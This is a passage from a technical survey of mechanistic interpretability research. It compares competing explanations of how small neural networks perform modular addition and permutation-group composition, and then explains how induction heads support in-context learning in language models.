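Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the neurons double the angle by running the network on every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how the neurons do this. They trained constant-attention networks modulo 59 and described each neuron's weights as waves with a size and a shift. In their main network, almost every neuron took in mostly one frequency and passed on the same one. Its output wave's shift was almost exactly twice its input wave's shift. Among neurons with the same frequency, the input shifts were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

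This pattern explains the doubling. Leaving aside the midpoint's distance from the centre, a neuron with input shift φ receives cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), and the ReLU cuts off the negative half of this wave. A wave cut in this way contains a part at twice the original frequency. The neuron's output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + 2φ), which matches that part. When many neurons with evenly spread shifts add up their outputs, the parts at other frequencies cancel. If there were infinitely many neurons, the sum would be an integral over all shifts:

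∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the clock formula, and the midpoint's distance turns it into the pizza formula. The network has a finite number of neurons, so it estimates the integral with rectangles, as students do by hand. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its shift determines the rectangle's position, its weights determine the width, and the function's value at that shift is the height.

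At the main network's four frequencies, this estimate differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 percent. Yip and colleagues could also guarantee, from the weights alone, that the error was at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. This bound is loose, but like other compact proofs, it does not require testing every pair of inputs. The account fit some networks better than others. Of 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons, and in 78 of those the shifts followed the doubling rule closely at every frequency.

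An experiment by He and colleagues supports the role of absolute values. They replaced the ReLU in a trained network without attention with other functions. With |x| or x², the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4 percent. The functions that worked give the same result for x and −x, which angle doubling requires because it gives the same result for opposite directions.

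Yip and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the logits of the whole network. The clock formula accounted for 98 percent of the variation and the pizza formula for only 86 percent. This seemed to contradict the pizza account, even though the network had constant attention and therefore added the two points first.

The cause was a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main one. Its contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

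−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)),

which has the same form as the contribution of Zhong and colleagues' partner circles. For opposite pairs, where the main contribution vanishes, it favours the right answer. For pairs close together, where the main contribution is large, it reduces the lead. Suppose it has half the weight of the main one. On the 12-hour clock, the correct answer's score then changes from 0.87 to 0.62 for 2 + 4, from 0.50 to 0.75 for 11 + 7, and from 0 to 0.50 for 1 + 7. The scores become more equal, as they would be in a clock.

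The two papers are therefore compatible. Zhong and colleagues fitted the formulas to one circle at a time, which leaves out the doubled frequency, while Yip and colleagues fitted the complete network. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution of the absolute-value part of the ReLU, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent and the clock formula for 85 percent. A good fit to a network's final logits is weak evidence about the steps that produced them.

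### One template for all the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for a description that covers the clock, the pizza and simpler networks. They began with a known result, the Chinese Remainder Theorem. It implies that a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 together determine the number modulo 91, because 91 = 7 × 13 and the two factors share no divisor greater than 1. For example, a number that leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 must be 10 modulo 91. A network could add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 and combining the results.

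McCracken and colleagues expected networks to do this whenever the modulus could be split into factors. Networks that added modulo 66 did favour frequencies that divide 66, but they often learned only one of these, along with others that do not divide 66. Neurons at both kinds of frequency behaved alike, so the team loosened the theorem to cover both.

A wave of frequency 11 modulo 66 takes the same value on all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Each such set of 11 numbers is a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. Because 67 is prime, a wave of frequency 11 modulo 67 has no such blocks, but it still takes similar values on certain sets of numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such set, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them. The five frequencies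 in Nanda and colleagues' network together ruled out every wrong answer in this way. McCracken and colleagues call this procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

They also proved how many frequencies it needs. By their formula, five randomly chosen frequencies are enough for modulus 59 to give the right answer a 90 percent chance of beating every other answer by a margin of at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks also grew logarithmically. This helps explain why transformers can work with only a few frequencies, although the largest possible margin requires all of them. A one-layer network without attention also switched from all frequencies to a few when they gave it a trainable embedding or more layers, but they do not know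 why.

The whole account assumes what the authors call simple neurons. Before the ReLU, a simple neuron adds one wave in a and one wave in b, both at the same frequency:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

To test this, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with fitted formulas in many networks of varying design, depth and training settings. In most cases, the replacement did not reduce accuracy. In transformers, simple neurons fitted the first layer well, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

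The coset part of the theory is less informative than it sounds. Under its definition, a run of neighbours of any length on the circle counts as an approximate coset, so every wave-shaped neuron qualifies, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's contribution is evidence that neurons in very different networks carry the same kind of wave, and a prediction of how many frequencies they need.

### The case against the clock

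McCracken and colleagues still treated the clock and the pizza as different circuits that follow one template. In December 2025, most of the same team argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention use the same mechanism, and that it resembles the pizza.

They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and recorded the input to each neuron's ReLU for all 3,481 pairs. Each pair then becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If attention has already added the angles, as in their definition of the clock, pairs with the same sum fall on the same point, and all the points lie on a circle. If attention has only added the two embeddings, the points fill a disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza.

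If the shifts for a and b follow the same distribution, simple neurons can provably produce only two shapes, neither of which is the clock's circle. The points form a disc if the two shifts in each neuron are equal, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if they are independent.

They then examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. The network published as a clock showed the same disc as the one published as a pizza. In the group of neurons they plotted for each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation.

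To check whether this was typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks, or 703 of each design according to the appendix. Besides constant and ordinary attention, they tested two designs without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that places them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most, which has a = b if the neuron's two shifts are equal. The neurons of both attention designs clustered around such pairs. On a measure of the difference between two distributions, constant and ordinary attention were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.21 away from the side-by-side design, which formed a torus. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

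### How much of the clock survives

The theorem cannot settle the matter because it assumes simple neurons, and a neuron that receives cos(w(a + b)) from attention, as in the clock, is not one. The case depends on whether real neurons fit that assumption. The published network is the best evidence on this, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not choose its training settings and the disc appears in its activations whether or not the theorem applies.

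Other results in the same paper suggest that ordinary attention still makes a difference. Some first-layer neurons in those networks combine the simple pattern with a wave at the summed angle, which the authors take as a sign that attention multiplies weakly. They also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two metrics, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Neither metric separated the two designs in every case, but on the same kind of measure the designs were 0.78 apart for gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference, and 0.21 apart for distance irrelevance.

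The disc also does not explain some of the earlier evidence. In a pure pizza, a circle's accuracy would depend on a − b, but when Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the ordinary-attention network, its accuracy did not. The weak multiplication in attention might account for this, but someone would have to show that removing it brings the dependence back.

The comparison covers only networks that add modulo 59, so it does not include Nanda and colleagues' network, which adds modulo 113. The statistics on shifts cover only one-layer networks. The assumption of simple neurons has wider support because McCracken and colleagues tested it at other moduli and under many training settings. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports single-frequency neurons in networks that add modulo 15, but those networks have no attention, so they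 cannot show whether attention adds angles.

The findings conflict with Nanda and colleagues' account less than the dispute suggests. The neurons they described as roughly multiplying two waves receive the sum of those waves, as simple neurons do, and the product appears only after the ReLU. This is compatible with a disc before the ReLU and clock-like logits at the end. But the disc contradicts the stronger claim that attention finishes adding the angles before the signal reaches the neurons.

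On present evidence, ordinary attention in these small networks mostly adds the two points and multiplies a little, and most of the combining of angles happens in the neurons. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, so this conclusion rests largely on one group's work.

### Why the clock seemed right

The clock is the easier account to explain because most people already add hours this way, and it has remained the standard one. Zhong and colleagues described the pizza alternative in 2023, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still says that the network adds angles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) presents addition on several circles as one of the first clear examples of a general circuit. The name is also used for other tasks, as in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which is about modular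 multiplication.

The clock explanation had passed demanding tests, but most of them concerned features that the clock shares with the pizza. Both mechanisms place the numbers on circles, use a few frequencies and score the answers with cos(w(a + b − c)). Removing a key frequency damages both. A good fit to the clock formula can also reveal little about the mechanism. The formula accounted for 98 percent of the variation in Yip and colleagues' network, even though that network's attention cannot multiply.

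Researchers could tell that the clock was wrong for some networks without knowing about the pizza. Under the clock formula, the correct answer always gets the same score, and a plot of the scores showed that in these networks it did not. Zhong and colleagues then looked for a procedure with equal gradients and a dependence on a − b, and built one from trigonometry they already knew. Nobody had described this procedure before, but it can be explained in a few lines.

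A familiar explanation is therefore risky because analysts may stop looking once it fits, especially if they have nothing to compare it with. Here the correction came from deliberately changing the network's design to remove the step that the clock was supposed to need. The modified network still solved the task, so analysts had to work out how.

### When two networks use the same algorithm

Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that both search a network by visiting all of a point's neighbours before moving further out, but store the points differently, one in a linked list and the other in a queue. At that level of detail, all their networks share one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues counted two because they looked at how each circle combines its inputs. Moisescu-Pareja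 and colleagues compare shapes, so they consider constant and ordinary attention nearly the same, and even treat the torus as related to the disc because a torus can be flattened into a disc.

Sun and Toneva reach a similar conclusion from theory. They call a description at a chosen level of detail an "interpretation", to distinguish it from an algorithm that is independent of any level. They show that definitions of sameness do not work unless they specify a level. A claim that networks "universally" learn one algorithm is therefore incomplete until it states the level.

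The choice of description still matters, because descriptions at different levels predict different things. McCracken and colleagues' template predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, which neither the clock nor the pizza formula does. But it does not predict which pairs a network will get wrong when only one circle is left. That requires knowing whether the network averages the two points or adds their angles.

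## Permutation groups: three explanations of the same network

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks that mathematicians study in group theory. In 2023, researchers used group theory to extend the Fourier account of modular addition to the whole family. They reported that networks follow the extended algorithm when they learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two other teams then studied the same kind of network on the same task, and each reached a different explanation.

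### Groups in a small example

A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members into another member. One member changes nothing, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and when you combine several members in a row, you can start with any neighbouring pair and get the same result. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, where 0 changes nothing and 112 undoes 1.

The rearrangements, or permutations, of three cards in places 1, 2 and 3 form another group. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and here the order matters. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 takes the card in place 1 to place 3, while the opposite order takes it to place 2. By convention, the product ab means b first and then a.

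| Permutation | Card in place 1 goes to | Place 1 receives the card from | Number of swaps | Cards that stay put | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | even | 3 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | odd | 1 | 0 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | odd | 1 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | odd | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 | 2 | 3 | even | 0 | −1 |
| 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 | 3 | 2 | even | 0 | −1 |

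A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. "No change" and "swap 2 and 3" form one, because both leave the card in place 1 where it is, and so does any combination of them. This subgroup divides the six permutations into three cosets of two, grouped either by where the card in place 1 goes or by where the card that ends up in place 1 comes from. The last two rows of the table show that the two groupings differ. The three even permutations form another subgroup, whose cosets are the even and the odd permutations.

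A representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of the members' product. If the corners of an equilateral triangle stand for three cards, each permutation of the cards is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. This representation is irreducible, meaning it does not split into smaller ones, because no line through the centre stays in place under all six matrices. A simpler irreducible representation, the sign, assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the triangle's matrices, it equals the number of cards that stay put minus one, so it is largest when no card moves.

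Five objects have 120 permutations, which form a group with 156 subgroups and seven irreducible representations. The standard representation is the counterpart of the triangle, and its 4 × 4 matrices permute five evenly spaced corners in four-dimensional space. The networks in this dispute receive two permutations, a and b, and must output their product. They have no attention layers. Each neuron looks up one number for a and one for b, adds them and applies a ReLU. The output weights then turn the results into scores for the 120 possible answers.

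### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such a network multiplies representation matrices. In their account, it looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), and its neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab). The output weights then score each candidate c by

trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹.

If c is the product ab, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. The clock algorithm is a special case for modular addition, where ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, each frequency w corresponds to a separate irreducible representation, and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)).

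Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of this algorithm. They credit its core idea to Sam Marks and say the project began with a conversation at a party, where Marks and Joe Benton saw the link between permutations and representation theory. They then looked for the algorithm's steps in the network, and modeled most of their tests on those Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition.

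The evidence for Chughtai and colleagues' explanation looked strong. In their main network, the logits correlated with the traces of the sign and standard representations and no others. These two traces accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the logits, and keeping only them lowered the loss by 70 percent. The input weights lay almost entirely in the 17 dimensions, out of 120, that belong to these two representations. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' outputs that matched ρ(ab), the standard representation's matrix for ab, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They could also recover this matrix from the neurons almost exactly. They found similar results in networks trained on six other groups.

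But they never showed how ReLU neurons multiply two matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3 percent of the variation in the outputs, and their account left another 12.1 percent unexplained. Recovering ρ(ab) is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the network's last step is weighted addition. Any mechanism that gives the right answer must therefore leave information about ab in the neurons' outputs, and a suitable change of coordinates may reveal it.

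The group has two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices, the standard one and a version of it multiplied by the sign. Across 50 networks, the standard one appeared far more often, and Chughtai and colleagues could not say why. They had expected networks to learn representations with small matrices more often, but to learn those of equal size about equally often.

### Responding to cosets

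In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up with 128 networks for permutations of five objects and 100 for permutations of six. They also began with a Fourier transform for groups, and saw the same concentration on single representations. A plot of the numbers that one neuron stored for the 120 permutations of five objects gave them the decisive clue. The numbers took a few distinct values, each corresponding to one coset of a subgroup with 20 members.

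They then searched for such a subgroup for every neuron, trying all 156 in the networks for five objects and all 1,455 in those for six. Their measure divides the variation within the cosets by the variation over all permutations, so 0 means a neuron responds identically to all members of a coset. Over 99.2 percent of the neurons scored below 1, a lenient threshold, but most scored below one millionth. Removing the neurons at or above 1 left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects and lowered it to 98 and 99 percent in the other two.

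In terms of cards, one of their example neurons helps to check whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. The permutation b comes first and takes that card to some place j. Then a fills place 1 with the card from some place i. The card from place 5 ends up in place 1 only if i and j are the same. The neuron stores these numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for a, if i is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
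| Number for b, if j is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose b takes the card from place 5 to place 3. If a fills place 1 from place 3, the neuron adds 0 and 0 and outputs 0. If a fills it from place 2, the sum is 2 and the neuron outputs 2. If a fills it from place 4, the sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. A positive output therefore proves that the card did not reach place 1, but an output of 0 is ambiguous until it is combined with the output of a partner neuron with all signs reversed. Together, the two neurons measure the distance between i and j, like the two-neuron network described at the start.

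When either neuron is active, its output weights lower the score of every permutation that moves the card in place 5 to place 1, relative to the others. Other neurons do the same for the remaining 24 combinations of starting and final place. The right answer's score isn't lowered in this way, because the neurons that would lower it are inactive. A wrong answer puts at least two cards in the wrong places, and the neurons for those combinations lower its score.

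None of this requires multiplying matrices, and Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network does so except in the neurons for the sign. In their explanation, the scores correlate with the traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c share. For the cosets in this example, the count is the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place. The trace is that number minus one, as in the table for three cards, so a network that counts matching cards will produce scores that rise and fall with the trace.

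Stander and colleagues also found evidence that fits only the coset explanation. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero between neurons for different subgroups of the same type, which often share a representation. Nothing in the matrix account would lead neurons to group by coset.

### Tests that could not tell the mechanisms apart

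Stander and colleagues' causal interventions were less conclusive. They replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what otherwise takes two, and the loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account neither predicts this drop nor rules it out, because it does not specify how the neurons multiply.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53, and the results supported the same conclusion. Since 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the required kind, only the approximate ones that later work on modular addition described.

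| Change to the network | Five objects: accuracy | Five objects: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the numbers for a and b | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign of a's numbers only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

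Swapping the numbers for a and b was meant to show that the two inputs play different roles, as they must when order matters. But the swap also ruined networks that add, where order does not matter, because they had learned a different set of numbers for each input. The coset account passed every test, but so would other mechanisms in which the ReLU matters mainly through its absolute-value component, as in the pizza algorithm.

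### A small set of vectors

Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that both earlier teams had missed. The networks learn a set of vectors that the representation's matrices move among themselves, just as the triangle's six matrices move its three corners among themselves. They call such a set a ρ-set. For the standard representation of five objects, it consists of the five evenly spaced corners. In networks for four objects, they could plot the learned vectors directly, and these formed a tetrahedron.

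The ρ-set explains where the numbers in the coset neuron come from. Choose a direction in the four-dimensional space and measure the height of each corner along it. In the example, the heights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron's number for a is the height of corner i, and its number for b is minus the height of corner j. All 25 combinations of a starting place s and a final place t use the same five heights, so each neuron computes

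ReLU(height of corner i − height of corner j),

where b takes s to j and a takes i to t. The output weight for a candidate c also follows from the corners. If they have length 1, it is −1 when c takes s to t, and ¼ otherwise.

With these values, the outputs of the 25 neurons always add up to 40. The right answer has weight ¼ on every active neuron, so it scores 10. The highest-scoring wrong answers have weight −1 instead on one neuron whose output is 2, so they score 7.5. The reversed partner neurons are unnecessary because the height differences for a wrong answer add up to zero, so at least one is positive and lowers that answer's score.

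The lead of 2.5 is the same for all 14,400 pairs because the score depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is "no change" exactly when c is ab. The calculation also explains the absolute-value result. A ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, and the half-input terms cancel over the whole circuit. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles every lead, which roughly squares a loss this small.

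Any neuron of this form belongs to a single representation and is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that stored numbers with both properties must come from a ρ-set. Both earlier teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly without explaining how they fit together. Under the coset account, many other sets of five numbers would also cancel when i equals j, including some that would barely score the right answer above the others. That account also barely covered the output weights and omitted a constant that the network adds to each score.

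The ρ-set account also resolves the puzzle about the two representations with 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set of the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest ρ-set of the other has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100. Across all the representations, how often networks learn each one follows the size of its smallest ρ-set rather than the size of its matrices. Chughtai and colleagues collected those frequencies before anyone had thought of ρ-sets, so the match is good independent support for the account.

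### Compact proofs

Since the earlier explanations had passed their authors' tests, Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter one. They turned to compact proofs, which Jason Gross and colleagues had used in 2024 on networks that pick the largest of four numbers. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input. For permutations it has four steps:

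1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that hurts the right answer.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead exceeds that limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

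A wrong explanation produces a weak guarantee, never a false one, because its idealised network differs too much from the real one. A good explanation saves work by revealing regularities. In the ρ-set account, the lead is the same for every pair, so the second step requires running the idealised network only once.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair of permutations. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was 0 percent for every network, and they could not obtain a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either. These results don't refute the earlier observations, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices,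 and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions for the coset version may have been needlessly pessimistic.

The other 55 networks also answer almost every pair correctly, but nobody has a comparably good explanation of how. Inspection showed that the ρ-set account fails in about 45 of them. Some do not use the same direction for all their neurons, and these have higher losses and larger weights, as if training had got stuck at a poor solution. Others lack neurons for some combinations of corners. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the pizza network's neurons approximate an integral. The remaining ten or so seem to fit the account, but the guarantee for them fell short of 95 percent.

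All 100 networks show the concentration on single representations and on cosets that the earlier papers reported. An analyst who checked only for those patterns would have counted every network as explained. Wu and colleagues found the gaps because the proofs failed.

### Known mathematics in the mistake and in the correction

The matrix account elegantly generalised a result that had already passed demanding tests, and it fitted the correlations well. But most of those correlations concerned which representations appear in the weights and scores, and the three accounts largely agree on that. The matrix account was wrong about how the neurons combine the two inputs, a step nobody had observed directly. The evidence for the clock was also weakest at this step. Generalising the Fourier account carried the same gap in the evidence over to a new task, where the mathematics made multiplication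 seem even more natural.

The correction relied on known mathematics just as much. Anyone could have seen that a neuron's numbers fell on a few values, but recognising the groups of permutations behind them required the concept of a coset. Testing the idea on every neuron required a complete list of subgroups, which mathematicians had already compiled. Wu and colleagues took the representation matrices from a computer algebra program. They guessed that a neuron's output matrix is the product of its two input matrices, by analogy with what Yip and colleagues had found in modular addition, and then checked the guess against the weights.

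This kind of search needs a task whose possible structures someone has already catalogued. Even then it soon becomes impractical, because the permutations of twelve objects have more than ten billion subgroups. Stander and colleagues point out that they knew every possible input and worked on one of the best-studied objects in mathematics. They still found the project difficult, and wrote that "the circuits we found surprised us".

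### What such networks provably learn

Theorists have since derived part of this structure from the training process. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, for every finite group and from almost any random start, each neuron learns a single irreducible representation or a pair of mirror-image ones. The neuron's matrices also take a rank-one form, in which one column and one row determine all the entries, and each layer's matrix is proportional to a product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had observed the same form in trained networks.

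The proof assumes neurons that square their input, training on every pair, and a simplified loss that is accurate only while the scores are small. It establishes perfect accuracy only for groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter, though experiments suggest that networks reach it for other groups too. The proof also does not imply that the vectors in different neurons form a ρ-set, so it does not predict cosets. The type of neuron may affect which representations a network learns. In the squaring networks, representations with larger matrices tend to win more often, because random starting weights contain more of them, but in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 ReLU networks, the largest representation never appeared.

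Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks starting with very small weights learn the representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded as numbers.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, went further and calculated, before training a network, where its input weights would end up. They reasoned that the weights must end up in a subspace made up of complete irreducible representations, because relabelling the permutations consistently does not change the task. Those representations must also distinguish all the permutations, which the sign representation cannot do. For five objects, the smallest subspaces that qualify have 16 of the 120 dimensions, and there are exactly two, one for each representation with 4 × 4 matrices.

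In twenty networks trained without constraints, a median of 90.5 percent of the input weights, measured by squared size, ended up in one of these subspaces, compared with 13.3 percent expected by chance. When Jeong and colleagues confined networks to the subspace from the start, the networks reached 95 percent accuracy on unseen pairs after a median of 150 steps instead of 64,050. A five-dimensional subspace that they took from the coset account was too small to fit even the training pairs, but it worked once they enlarged it to include the whole representation.

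All twenty free networks learned the representation that the coset neurons use. Jeong and colleagues do not know why, although starting the weights slightly closer to the other representation could reverse the result. Wu and colleagues' count of 25 neurons against 100 may explain it.

This prediction comes from the task alone, though it draws on the same representation theory as the earlier analyses. It would not have settled the dispute over the mechanism, because multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, checking where cards land and comparing the heights of corners all use the same 16 dimensions. An analyst who knew the subspace in advance would still have had to find out what the neurons do with it.

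## Learning from the prompt: induction heads and the gradient-descent hypothesis

The networks in the previous sections each learned one mathematical task during training. Language models can also learn a task from their prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, up →", a model will usually continue with "down", even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. One team looked inside small language models and found pairs of attention heads that continue repeated text. Others started with textbook methods for fitting a line to data and asked whether transformers apply them to the examples in a prompt.

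### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. The circuit that completes "Petunia Durs" with "ley" works this way. Similarly, if a model splits "Tanaka" into "Tan" and "aka", an induction head would complete "Mr Tanaka bowed and Mrs Tan" with "aka".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
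| Token | Mr | Tan | aka | bowed | and | Mrs | Tan |
| Label added by the first head | – | Mr | Tan | aka | bowed | and | Mrs |

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head looks from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. Position 3 now carries "aka" together with a label recording that "Tan" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current position, and a list called a key from every position it may look at. Multiplying the query with a key gives a match score. Here the query represents the current token, "Tan", and the keys represent the labels, so only position 3 matches.
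3. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. If position 3 scores 8 and the others score 0, position 3 receives 99.8 percent.
4. The head copies "aka" from position 3 to position 7 and raises its logit.

The circuit needs two layers because the key at position 3 has to contain information about position 2, which a head in an earlier layer must put there. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even if the name never appeared in training.

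### How researchers found them

A team at Anthropic found induction heads in 2021 while reverse-engineering a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They measured which first-layer heads the second-layer heads read from. Several relied on one head that mostly attended to the previous token. On a paragraph of *Harry Potter*, these second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next. A programming error had made the measurement respond strongly to this kind of connection and overlook others. The corrected version still showed the link, but it also showed that two of the induction heads relied on a head that attended to tokens several positions back.

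Ordinary text is a weak test of the rule, since a model may have learned that "ley" often follows "Durs". The team therefore fed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the attended token.

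The definition describes behaviour that more than one mechanism can produce. In GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism. In the example above, an early head would find the first "Tan" and copy its position, 2, to the second "Tan". The induction head would then add one to that position and attend to position 3. Both mechanisms predict "aka", so the random-token test does not distinguish between them.

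Induction heads follow a rule that people already knew. Prediction by partial matching, a text-compression method from 1984, also predicts the next symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the most recent symbols. Olsson and colleagues compare induction heads to nearest-neighbour methods, which handle a new case by looking up the most similar old ones. The researchers learned from the model how attention heads can apply this rule, by moving labels one place along and then searching them, which was new. Anyone who has continued a repeated phrase would still recognise the rule once they saw the attention pattern.

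In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues later studied how training produces the circuit, using a modified transformer and a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. The time until one emerged grew with the square of the context length.

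### From copying to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or looser versions of them, might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference in loss jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, but one-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump.

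The models' mistakes changed too. After the jump, they were better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the *Harry Potter* passage, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" up to that point in the passage.

Something else could have caused both changes, such as a general ability to combine layers. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could blend a position's key with the key of the position before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. The jump then appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in models with two or more layers. The team also ablated heads one by one and found that almost all of the in-context learning in small models without MLP layers came from induction heads. They had no such ablations for their largest models and describe the evidence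 there as correlational.

In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that passed the random-token test also matched more abstract patterns. One followed a sentence across English, French and German versions. Another worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the same pair of categories. Olsson and colleagues suggest that these heads run the same search on more abstract features, but could not reverse-engineer them. The step-by-step account therefore comes from small models, and its extension to these heads is a hypothesis.

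### Function-vector heads

Literal copying cannot produce an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as "down" in the opening example. In 2023 and 2024, two other teams described heads whose output seems to encode the task. Researchers can average such a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming opposites, and insert the average while the model processes a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers. The model then becomes more likely to answer correctly. This encoding of the task is called a function vector.

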